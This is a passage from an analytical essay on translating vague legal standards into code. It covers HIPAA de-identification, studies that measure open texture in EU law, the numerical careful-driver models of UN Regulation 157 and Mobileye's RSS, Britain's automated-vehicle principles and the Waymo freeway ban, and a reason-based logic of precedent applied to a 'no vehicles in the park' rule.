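DeYoung and colleagues estimated that 47 of the 84 clauses would need little or no effort for each disclosure, and no expert knowledge. For example, a trained clerk can usually tell whether a message was about treatment. The other 37 need more effort, often from a doctor or a lawyer, because they involve, for example, professional judgement or whether a disclosure complied with another law.

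### Two ways to remove a patient's identity

DeYoung and colleagues suggested that a formal definition of de-identified data, meaning data that no longer identifies patients, would further reduce the auditors' work. The Privacy Rule does not restrict sharing such data and gives hospitals two ways to produce it. One is close to a rule and the other is a standard, so the two forms can be compared directly within one law.

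Under the first, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers and full-face photographs. It must reduce dates, such as the date of an admission, to the year alone, and group all ages over 89 as "90 or older". It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

Under the second, a statistical expert must determine that there is a "very small" risk that the recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results.

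```
route 1: (none of the 18 identifiers remains)
         and not (hospital actually knows the rest could identify someone)

route 2: (a qualified expert finds the risk very small)
         and (the expert documents the analysis)
```

Most of the first route is far easier to encode than a "very small" risk. A program can delete a column of telephone numbers or shorten a ZIP code. Names in doctors' notes are harder to find, and the last item on the list, any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, requires some judgement.

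The list can remove too little. Suppose 24,000 people live in an area that shares the first three digits of a ZIP code. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 150 are women born in 1961. A record may keep the area, the sex, the year of birth and the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is a disease that affects one woman in 1,000, the record probably describes the only woman in the area born that year who has it. A neighbour who knows she has the disease could find her record and learn everything else in it.

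The list can also remove too much. A researcher needs the month of each admission to study whether infections rise in winter, and more than three digits of a ZIP code to study whether people near a factory get ill more often. The hospital has to delete these details even from a table of a million common colds, where they might not help anyone identify a patient. The list is therefore both under-inclusive and over-inclusive, like Fuller's ban on sleeping in the station.

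An expert can address both problems. For the infection study, she might keep the month of admission and replace the rare disease with a broader category. But the hospital has to pay for her analysis and wait for it. Patients' privacy also depends on her assumptions about what other information the recipient could get. Another expert might make different assumptions, because the Rule does not set a number for a "very small" risk.

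The expert may also set a numerical threshold. For example, she may require every combination of birth year, sex, area and month to match at least 20 patients, which a program can check in seconds. She uses her judgement to choose 20 and to decide which details an outsider might already know. In effect, she has used the authority the regulation gives her to write a rule for one set of data. For a small table that few people will use, the list is probably cheaper. Paying an expert makes more sense for a large database that researchers will use for years, especially if they need dates.

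The "actual knowledge" condition keeps hospitals from relying on the list of 18 identifiers when they know that removing them has not hidden a patient's identity. If a hospital removes all 18 from the record of a woman who gave birth to quintuplets, but its staff know that newspapers have named the family, it cannot treat the record as de-identified. The table does not record what the staff know, so a person has to enter that information before a program can apply the condition.

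This condition is easier to meet than the expert's test because it depends on what the hospital knows, not what it could have found out. A hospital that never looks at the newspapers may lack the knowledge that would prevent it from meeting the condition. Banks that do not record who brings in cash deposits are in a similar position.

### Measuring open texture in other laws

The Carnegie Mellon team classified conditions in a law it had already spent a long time translating. Legislatures and agencies would benefit from a quicker way to estimate how much of a law needs human judgement before paying to encode it. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could find the difficult terms by reading the text. The study had 26 participants and used four European texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on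 data protection in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights.

The main results come from 20 law students working in ten pairs. Each pair read about 5,000 words and marked terms that seemed open-textured. As a guide, they asked whether a term could refer to more than one quantity, had a broad range of meanings, lacked an agreed definition, or involved a value such as liberty.

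Guitton and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If *p* is the share of terms on which they agree and *c* is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two students each mark 20 of the same 100 terms, but only 8 of their choices match. They agree on those 8 and on the 68 that neither marked, so *p* is 0.76. Two people who each marked 20 terms at random would agree on about 68 of the 100, mostly because they would both leave the same terms unmarked. Kappa is therefore only 0.25.

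The real students agreed about as much as this when they worked alone, with an average kappa of 0.24. The average of 0.70 that Guitton and colleagues emphasise comes from a second round, in which each student received the terms that only their partner had marked and decided which to add to their own list. In the invented example, if both students accepted half of their partner's extra terms, kappa would rise from 0.25 to 0.69.

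The second round therefore shows that students often accept a partner's suggestion, which is weaker evidence than finding the same terms independently. They were only adding terms, so agreement could hardly fall. Guitton and colleagues checked for careless answers by comparing the reasons students gave in each round, and found a similar mix of reasons. This makes random agreement less likely, but a student who deferred to a partner could also have given a sensible reason. The second round does resemble practice, however, because people who encode laws usually work in teams and discuss one another's suggestions.

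The results depend heavily on the method. The share of the GDPR's clauses that contain an open-textured term is 48% if a term counts only when both partners marked it independently, 65% using the terms agreed after the second round, and 75% if one student's opinion is enough. Across all four texts, the second-round list picked out 66% of clauses. An earlier list, which two students and two of the researchers had compiled, picked out 60%, mostly the same clauses. These figures do not describe law in general, because the researchers chose texts that they expected to contain many open-textured terms.

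Counting clauses also makes a law look harder to encode than counting conditions does. Even with standard message formats, 67 of the 84 health privacy clauses (80%) contain at least one condition that a person must check, but only 20% of all the conditions are of this kind. A coder who skipped every clause with a difficult term would leave out hundreds of conditions that a program could check.

Guitton and colleagues use "open texture" broadly, to include vagueness, ambiguity and disputed values. They even count "month", because a month can have 28 to 31 days. A coder can deal with that by adopting a convention, as Catala's developers did for leap days. Open texture in Waismann's sense is much harder to count, because it can affect words that nobody thinks to mark. Few readers, for example, would have marked as unclear a rule that reserves a lane for cars with at least two people in them.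 Guitton and colleagues mention a Texan driver, 34 weeks pregnant, who was ticketed for using such a lane. After the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, she challenged the ticket by arguing that her unborn child counted as the second person.

*Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes that large language models could find open-textured terms automatically. A model can read a whole legal code far more cheaply than pairs of law students can, but checking whether it has found the right terms is harder. The 2024 students' list contains 106 terms if both partners had to choose each term independently, 465 after the second round, and 761 if one student's choice was enough. A model that marked 465 terms might therefore match one of these lists well and another poorly.

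### Agreeing that a term is open

Even a perfect list of open-textured terms would not show how to apply them. Two lawyers may both mark "undue delay" in the GDPR as open-textured, then disagree about whether a company that waited five days to report a data breach had delayed unduly. They might also disagree about whether "month" is open-textured but calculate the same deadline in every case. Kappa measured agreement about the labels, so it does not show whether lawyers would agree about cases.

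The students scored each term's openness from 1 to 5. When both partners had marked a term, their scores differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Guitton and colleagues consider these differences small, but two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would differ by only 1.6 on average. The students therefore agreed much less about how open a term was than the kappa of 0.70 might suggest.

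Krištofík (2024), in *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*, gives a reason to expect disagreement about cases. He argues that lawmakers use indeterminate language so that whoever applies the law must make a value judgement. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, he distinguishes vague terms from contestable ones, which people interpret differently because they hold different values. For example, one person may think that electing representatives is enough for a democracy, while another thinks that citizens must vote on the issues themselves. Both can agree that the word is contestable and still disagree about what it requires.

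Krištofík concludes that such language limits what governments should automate, however good the technology becomes. The health privacy counts suggest applying that limit to individual conditions instead of whole areas of law, since even a clause that depends on a doctor's suspicion has other conditions that a program can check. A coder can use a list of open terms to identify which conditions to leave to officials, but the list doesn't show how much the officials' decisions will differ. To measure that, researchers have to give several people the same cases and compare their decisions.

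## The careful and competent driver in numbers: law for automated vehicles

When the program for US health privacy law reaches a condition it cannot check, an auditor can take a week to decide whether the condition is met. The software in a self-driving car may have less than a second to apply the brakes, which is too little time to consult a person about what "careful" means. Its engineers therefore have to decide beforehand how soon a careful driver notices a danger, how long she takes to react and how hard she brakes.

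### The driver inside UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on motorways and similar roads until they hand control back to the driver. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), it was the first regulation for a system that fully takes over from the driver for part of a journey. It came into force in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties. At first these systems could operate only up to 60 kilometres an hour. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130, provided that the car can change lanes by itself when it has to stop without the driver's help.

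The main duty is a standard. The system must be "free of unreasonable risks" and must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex defines "preventable" in a way engineers can test. They simulate a competent and careful human driver in the same situation, and the crash counts as preventable if that driver would have avoided it. The annex covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle in front brakes suddenly.

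The annex describes two versions of this driver. The first can brake but not steer, and for a cut-in she consists of a few numbers:

| What the driver does | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices that another vehicle is leaving its lane | When its centre is 0.375 m from the middle of the lane |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Moves from judging to braking | 0.75 seconds |
| Reaches full braking | 0.6 seconds, up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity |

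She treats the cut-in as dangerous only if the two vehicles would otherwise collide within two seconds.

### A van cuts in

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and a van in the next lane is doing 40. The van is 11 metres ahead when it starts to move across at a steady metre a second. The car is gaining on it by 5.56 metres a second, so they would collide in just under two seconds. The first model driver would respond like this:

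| Time | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The van starts to move across | 11.0 m |
| 0.375 s | The driver notices | 8.9 m |
| 0.775 s | She has judged the risk | 6.7 m |
| 1.525 s | She starts to brake | 2.5 m |
| About 2.0 s | She hits the van, still going 14 km/h faster than it | 0 m |

By this model, the crash was unpreventable. But the main text of the regulation has its own formula for cut-ins, and it gives a different answer. If the van keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision when

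*T* > *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35

Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second, and *T* is the number of seconds until the vehicles would collide, measured when the van's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a short delay before braking. If the van's wheel starts 0.8 metres from the marking, it reaches the measuring point after 1.1 seconds. The gap is then 4.9 metres and *T* is 0.88 seconds. The right-hand side comes to 0.81, which is less than *T*, so the car has to avoid the crash.

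The second model driver would also have avoided it. She anticipates trouble and starts to respond as soon as the van moves towards her. She begins braking 0.75 seconds later, at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared, and slows to the van's speed with about two metres to spare.

The two driver models in the annex therefore give different results on whether this crash was preventable, although the regulation describes both drivers as competent and careful. The manufacturer still has an answer, because the formula is binding and the annex is guidance. Under the annex, automated systems are also expected to prevent some crashes that a human driver could not. But the different results mean that "careful" could reasonably be translated into numbers in more than one way, much as Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed could.

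Engineers also have to simplify the van's movement to simulate it. Real drivers drift, hesitate and speed up, while the van in the example moves at a constant speed in both directions. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* compares how the model drivers perform in recorded manoeuvres and in simplified versions of them. The simplification affected the results by an amount that depended on the type of situation, the model driver and the test criterion. The model drivers also differ from real ones. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes, one of the two models generally braked later than the human drivers had.

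The regulation turns other vague words into numbers. A lane change must not force an approaching vehicle to "unreasonably decelerate". For an ordinary lane change, unless traffic law is more specific, this means the other vehicle should not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared.

An earlier version of the regulation also used the careful driver as a fallback. The UK government paper *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* quotes a sentence requiring the system, in conditions for which the regulation gave no specific test, to reduce risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The 2023 version omits this sentence from the paragraph but keeps the general duty to be free of unreasonable risks.

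### Mobileye's formula for the duty of care

Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, proposed a more general set of numbers, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Mobileye argued that absolute safety is impossible because a driver surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into theirs. People drive anyway because they make assumptions about what others will do. Traffic laws are mostly well defined, but the duty to take "reasonable care" depends on which assumptions are reasonable. Mobileye wrote these assumptions as mathematics and presented the result as one "interpretation" of the duty of care.

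One of its rules is not to hit someone from behind. To follow it, a driver must leave enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes suddenly. The safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

The rear car is travelling at speed *v* and the front car at speed *w*. During its response time *t*, the rear car might accelerate at a rate of up to *a*. The first two terms are the distance it covers in that time. The third is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at rate *b*, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop if it brakes at rate *B*.

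Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. The second model driver in the UN regulation supplies most of the values: a response time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², maximum braking of 6 m/s², and maximum braking of 7 m/s² for the other vehicle. If the rear car could also be accelerating at 2 m/s², the safe distance is 34 metres with comfortable braking and 21 metres with maximum braking. The regulation's own minimum following distance at that speed is 26.7 metres, based on a required time gap of 1.6 seconds.

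### Which of the numbers are physical facts

The two speeds are measurements. Tyres, brakes and computers limit the other values, but somebody has to choose a figure within those limits. For the rear car, *b* is how hard its driver must be prepared to brake. If *b* is set at 6, more cars fit on the road, but an emergency stop is rougher for passengers and leaves less spare braking capacity on a wet surface.

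The choice of *B*, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front for which a driver has to leave room, has even less to do with the car's own abilities. In one of the UN regulation's simulations, the vehicle in front brakes at about 10 m/s². If *B* is 10, the two safe distances rise to about 40 and 27 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, so the last term nearly disappears and the safe distances become 54 and 41 metres. A legislature could require drivers to leave that much room, but motorways would carry far less traffic. It could also decide that such crashes are too rare to justify the delay. Measurements of braking would inform this decision, but the legislature would still have to weigh safety against delay.

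*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, says RSS separates acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving. The paper calls these notions "fundamentally *social*" because they depend on what a particular society accepts. A gap that seems normal in one city's rush hour might be aggressive on a quiet road elsewhere.

Mathematical proof does not remove this dependence. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rules are meant to guarantee collision avoidance as a theorem, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) works through such theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. But the following-distance theorem holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than *B*. As with the British nationality program, the proof does not show that the rules are the right ones.

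RSS remains a proposal that regulators can draw on. No country's negligence law has replaced "reasonable care" with its formula, but parts of the approach have spread. The second driver in UN Regulation 157 calculates an unsafe distance with the same formula, minus the terms for acceleration, and the regulation fixes the values in it. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users but does not set the numbers. On behalf of Intel, which owned Mobileye, Elli and Weast (2021) argued in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* that the draft needed improvement.

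### Britain keeps the words

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 expresses its safety standard in words rather than numbers. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

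To gain approval under the Act, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A program can check a speed limit exactly, but someone still has to judge how often a vehicle may break it.

The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The ten principles, none of which contains a number, include responding to hazards proactively, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and interacting safely with the emergency services.

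The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, partly for lack of data. Suppose that careful drivers have a serious collision once in every 10 million miles. A fleet would have to cover about 30 million miles without a serious collision to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. No fleet on British roads is nearly large enough to do that. Police records are also unreliable for comparing one area with another, and collision figures become available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to approve them.

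The draft therefore defines careful driving by behaviour. In government workshops, members of the public found this natural, though they often thought "careful and competent" ambiguous without further explanation. British agencies have adapted the framework used to examine human drivers to assess automated vehicles as well. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method. It treats a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

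An examiner can notice things that a formula omits, such as a car that keeps its distance but confuses other road users. But examiners may disagree, and a manufacturer cannot fully predict the result from a written test. Britain has accepted some of the usual drawbacks of a standard in order to get decisions that better fit individual cases.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the government intends to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, so as of late 2026 the principles do not yet have legal force.

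### Global rules with fewer numbers

The United Nations moved in the same direction in June 2026, when its forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that belong to a 1958 agreement will recognize one another's approvals, so a manufacturer needs approval from only one of them to sell a vehicle in all of them. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition.

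The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice that it received the version for the 1958 agreement on 28 July. Countries have six months from the notice to object, and officials expect this version to take effect in January 2027.

UN Regulation 157 specifies exactly which cut-ins a manufacturer's cars must handle. The new rules mostly require a safety case instead, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with setting a single bright-line measure of performance. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe regulations that rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and on-road monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

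The proposed guidance keeps the careful driver as what it calls a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises the proposal. They could compare their system with a model driver, describe how a careful driver should behave, or do both, and the guidance would not presume any one approach to be better. The forum was due to discuss the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

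This resembles the US Supreme Court's retreat from Holmes's rule for railway crossings, except that the judgment comes earlier. Pokora learned whether he had been careful only after a train hit him and his case reached the Court. A manufacturer submits its safety case before selling the car, and an authority accepts or rejects it. By the time anyone rides in the car, the manufacturer has put definite numbers for braking and distance into its software, although the law has not fixed them in advance for everyone.

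### Waymo's average and Waymo's mistakes

A numerical test can also measure results, such as how often people get hurt. The British government's consultation, *Automated vehicles*, cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. The research covered 56.7 million of the company's driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer serious injury crashes than with human drivers.

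California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for construction (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in other states while it reviewed its performance.

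The good record and the ban are compatible, because an average can hide poor performance in a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in a thousand runs past roadworks, and that Waymo's cars are three times as dangerous as human drivers there but 85% safer everywhere else. If human drivers crash equally often in both places, Waymo's overall advantage falls only from 85% to 84.7%. An injury rate would also have excluded the incidents on Route 101, since nobody was hurt.

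Negligence law judges conduct in a particular situation. A driver who has gone thirty years without an accident can still be careless on the day she drives into a group of road workers, and her record would not be a defence. A regulator deciding about a permit has a different task, to which a long safety record is relevant. But California's regulator acted on repeated mistakes, citing "recurring incursions" that had continued despite the company's attempts to correct them.

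A mistake by one automated car is also better evidence of how the rest of its fleet will drive than one person's mistake is of how other people will drive. If a person misreads a line of traffic cones, other drivers will probably read it correctly. Waymo's cars run similar software, so if one misreads a closure, the others may too, as three cars in the same closure suggest.

On the other hand, a ban can cause harm that does not appear in the incident reports. If passengers switch to human drivers for freeway journeys, and those drivers crash more often, injuries could increase overall. California would need figures for freeway driving alone to know whether this was likely, because an average over all roads does not show how safe the cars are on freeways. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough should also involve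 legal, regulatory and ethical issues. Road workers, for example, might reasonably object to a system that made passengers safer by putting them in more danger. Under Britain's draft principles, manufacturers should similarly avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users.

Neither numerical model would have caught the Waymo incidents. The cut-in formula applies when another vehicle moves into the lane, and the RSS following distance applies when there is a vehicle ahead. A car could satisfy both while driving down an empty lane behind a row of cones. Britain's first draft principle covers this case by requiring vehicles to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks.

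The rule "do not enter a closed lane" is easy to code, but a closed lane is hard to recognise from cones, signs, parked lorries and a worker's gestures. "Closed" therefore becomes another undefined condition that the car must judge from its sensor data. UN Regulation 157 partly avoids the problem by listing road construction among the events in which a system may need to hand control back to the driver, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over.

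### Who gets to choose

A company that sets *b* at 6 instead of 4 lets its cars follow 13 metres closer at 60 kilometres an hour. Its customers may arrive sooner, but the people in front bear part of the risk and have no say in the choice. Like the coder who defined "reasonable to pay" by an income limit, the company has no authority to decide for everyone else what the law requires.

The numbers in UN Regulation 157 have better authority because governments adopted them under a treaty, though industry still took part. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists filings from July 2021 in which the trade bodies for carmakers and their suppliers raised concerns about the proposed performance model and submitted a paper on which rates of deceleration were feasible. Regulators need this expertise, since a formula that no car can satisfy is useless. But carmakers also benefit from a careful-driver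 standard that is easy to meet, so governments have reason to check the figures against how people really brake.

The new global rules let manufacturers decide more for themselves and leave authorities to review their decisions. Two approved cars might therefore follow at 21 and 34 metres, each with a safety case in which the manufacturer describes the distance as careful. This is not obviously wrong, since human drivers vary at least as much, but an authority that accepts both should be able to explain why. Britain's draft principles also require any comparison with human drivers to use data representative of unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers in Great Britain.

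### Care, or evidence of care

Numerical rules adopted by a government may not settle whether a car was driven carefully. Under UN Regulation 157, a system that meets the formula must still avoid any collision it can avoid safely, including one that the model driver could not have avoided, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval. In negligence cases, English and American courts generally treat obeying a safety regulation as evidence of care, but can still find that a careful person would have done more. Similarly, a Montana driver who stays below the speed limit can still be driving too fast for fog.

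Suppose the van had cut in slightly closer, so that the formula no longer required the automated car to avoid it, and the van's driver was injured and sued. The manufacturer could show that the first model driver would have crashed too. The van's driver could answer that the second model driver would have stopped in time, or that the car's sensors detected the van moving long before a person would have. The court would have to choose between these arguments, but the dispute would be over tenths of a second and rates of braking, which is narrower than a dispute over whether the car was "careful".

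Failing to meet a numerical requirement does not prove carelessness either. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car is suddenly closer than the minimum following distance. The regulation requires it to restore the gap at the next opportunity without braking harshly, unless there is an emergency. A program that recorded every short gap as a breach would wrongly count gaps that other drivers caused.

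A legislature could go further and provide that a car that meets the numbers has taken reasonable care. Manufacturers would then know their liability in advance, and courts would have less to decide. But people injured in situations the numbers did not cover, such as a closed lane, would have no claim in negligence, just as Pokora would have had none under Holmes's rule. The case for fixed numbers is stronger when an authority approves a car, because one decision covers thousands of vehicles and the authority can require more evidence alongside the test. After a crash, a court knows the facts of one situation and can ask whether the numbers fit it.

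## Settling "vehicle" by precedent: a logic of reasons

The engineers of an automated car have to put numbers on "careful" before the car can drive. A program for the park rule can instead use precedent to interpret "vehicle", because courts classify objects one case at a time and later courts normally have to respect earlier decisions. Once a court has held that a moped is a vehicle, the program can compare a motor scooter with the moped without a definition that covers both.

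### Comparing cases by their factors

The British nationality program left its user to resolve open terms. Bench-Capon and Visser's *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* describes other programs that try to resolve such terms from decided cases.

The best-known of these programs, HYPO, dealt with trade secrets. It compared cases along dimensions, such as how many people knew the secret. Suppose a firm won its case although it had told ten outsiders the secret. A firm that told only two is stronger on this dimension, and one that told twelve is weaker. A later program, CATO, described cases by factors, which are typical patterns of facts that favour one side. It had thirteen for each side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that CATO starts its argument for a side by citing the precedent, among those that side won, that shares the most factors with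 the new case.

A large overlap makes a precedent useful to an advocate, but it does not show whether a judge has to follow it. Programs like these also depend on someone listing the right features. Alexander Silverman's program for the park rule could not handle Fuller's memorial because it had no way to distinguish a statue from an ordinary vehicle.

### How one decision binds the next

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond argued in 2005 that precedents bind later courts through reasons rather than rules. Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) developed this idea into a logic called the reason model.

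The model describes a case by the factors present, the side that won, and the winning reason, which is the set of factors on which the court rested its decision. By deciding as it did, the court ranked that reason above everything on the losing side. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives a formal definition. If *R* is the winning reason and *L* is the set of factors that favoured the losing side, then

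*U* < *V* whenever *U* ⊆ *L* and *R* ⊆ *V*

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". *U* is any selection of the losing factors, and *V* is any set of winning-side factors that includes *R*. The second condition assumes that an extra factor for one side never weakens that side's reason.

Two precedents contradict each other if one ranks *U* below *V* and the other ranks *V* below *U*. A later court may reach any decision that does not create a contradiction. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* describes a shortcut for checking for contradictions. Two decisions for opposite sides contradict each other only if the winning reason in each was also present in the other case.

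```
contradicts(new, old) = (the outcomes differ)
                        and (old.reason is present in new.facts)
                        and (new.reason is present in old.facts)
```

To classify a new object, the program tests a decision for each side. It uses all of that side's factors as the reason, because a reason with more factors is less likely to have lost in an earlier case. A side without factors cannot win, since a court needs a reason for its decision.

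Precedent requires the classification "vehicle" if only that decision is possible, and forbids it if only the opposite decision is possible. If both are possible, precedent merely permits it, and the program asks a person to decide.

### A moped, a scooter, a tricycle and an ambulance

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) apply Horty's model to Hart's park. They suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its motor can take it to speeds that endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation.

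| Object | Factors for "vehicle" | Factors against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moped (decided) | Dangerous speed | Recreation | Vehicle, because of its speed |
| Motor scooter | Dangerous speed | Recreation | Required |
| Child's tricycle | None | Recreation | Forbidden |
| Ambulance | Dangerous speed | Emergency use | Permitted |

In the moped case, the court ranked speed above recreation. A court that let the scooter in because people ride it for fun would rank recreation above speed, contradicting the precedent. The scooter is therefore a vehicle, even though the program contains no definition of the word.

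The tricycle stays outside the ban because no factor on the list favours calling it a vehicle. This result does not depend on the moped, and it is fragile. If the coder added "carries a person on wheels" as a factor, there would be a reason on each side that no court had compared, and ruling that the tricycle is a vehicle would change from forbidden to permitted.

The precedents don't settle whether the ambulance is allowed. A court could admit it by ranking emergencies above speed, or exclude it by ranking them the other way. Either ranking is consistent with the one about recreation. The court's choice will bind later courts. If it admits the ambulance, it must also admit a police motorcycle on an emergency call, but not an ambulance whose crew have driven in for a picnic.

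Calling an ambulance "not a vehicle" makes sense only as shorthand for "the ban does not cover it". The model thus combines two questions that Schauer separated: whether a word applies and whether the law should follow the word. This can be an advantage because the program can refer the ambulance to a person even if the coder wrote no exception for emergencies, though somebody still has to list emergency use as a factor.

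Horty argues that courts do not need a settled core of meaning, because the ranking of reasons determines how a word applies. But suppose a florist drives a van through the park to deliver flowers. If "making a delivery" is listed as a factor against the ban, the program's output will be that the van might not be a vehicle, because no court has weighed that factor. Hart would have put the van in the core of "vehicle". A coder could avoid the problem by leaving deliveries off the list, on the ground that the makers of the rule obviously meant to keep delivery vans out of the park. But that is a judgement about what the rule means, so the choice of factors depends on something like Hart's core.

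### The stated reason and the bare result

Suppose the moped was also noisy, although the court mentioned only its speed. A quiet but equally fast electric scooter now arrives at the gate. Under the reason model, the scooter must count as a vehicle, because the court relied on speed alone.

A rival theory, the result model, ignores the court's stated reason. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes it, a precedent binds a court only if the new case has every factor that supported the earlier outcome and no additional factor against that outcome. The quiet scooter lacks one of the factors that supported excluding the moped, so the court would be free to let it in.

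Real courts sometimes avoid a precedent in a similar way, by reinterpreting it. Mullins cites common employment, an English doctrine under which employers were not liable when one employee injured another. Before its abolition, the House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity. A court that wanted to admit the scooter could likewise decide that the moped case had depended on speed and noise together. Mullins proves that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the reasons courts state no longer bind anyone. He prefers to treat the practice as a limited form of overruling.

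A coder could try to deal with the scooter by adding "quiet" as a factor against the ban. The court could then distinguish the moped in the ordinary way, by pointing to a new factor. But Mullins warns that the absence of a factor does not always help the other side. In a trade secrets case, bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against a defendant, but having bribed nobody doesn't count in his favor. The program also must not assume that a scooter is quiet merely because nobody recorded any noise, which would repeat the mistake about the abandoned baby's unknown parents.

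### Does open texture shrink?

Heydari and Leowald argue that as courts decide more cases, precedent settles more open questions. One of their examples comes from American constitutional law, where courts ask whether an activity is "economic in nature". Since the Supreme Court decided *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a court that asks this about growing marijuana at home for medical use has to follow the answer in that case.

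With a fixed list of factors, the argument is sound. Suppose speed and noise favour calling something a vehicle, and recreation and emergency use count against it. There are nine combinations with at least one factor on each side. The moped decision settles two of them: speed against recreation, with or without noise. If a court then cites the emergency to admit an ambulance with its siren on, that decision settles all six combinations that include an emergency. Only noise against recreation remains open, as with a slow but noisy toy car.

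Then somebody arrives on a mobility scooter, and a court has to consider disability for the first time. This raises the number of combinations from nine to 21, and the number left open from one to seven. The earlier decisions still stand, but they do not rank disability against speed or noise. New machines and new uses for old ones can keep adding factors, much as Waismann expected. But the count treats every combination as equally common, and common disputes tend to reach the courts early. The share of real disputes that precedent leaves open could therefore fall even as the number of open combinations grows.

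Courts also reopen questions that seemed settled. Heydari and Leowald note that Horty's illustration comes from a dispute over whether a dredge was a "vessel". In 1992 an American appeals court held that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. According to IRMI's *Supreme Court Rules a Dredge Is a Jones Act Vessel*, the court relied on that precedent in 2000 to rule against Stewart, a worker on the dredge *Super Scoop* who was suing his employer as a seaman. A program with the appeals court's precedents would have reported the question as closed. But in 2005 the Supreme Court held that the dredge was a vessel. According to the Sea Grant Law Center, a legal research centre at the University of Mississippi, the Court distinguished craft permanently attached to the shore or seabed from craft that are only temporarily immobile. A program therefore has to record which court made each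 decision, which courts it binds and whether it still stands.

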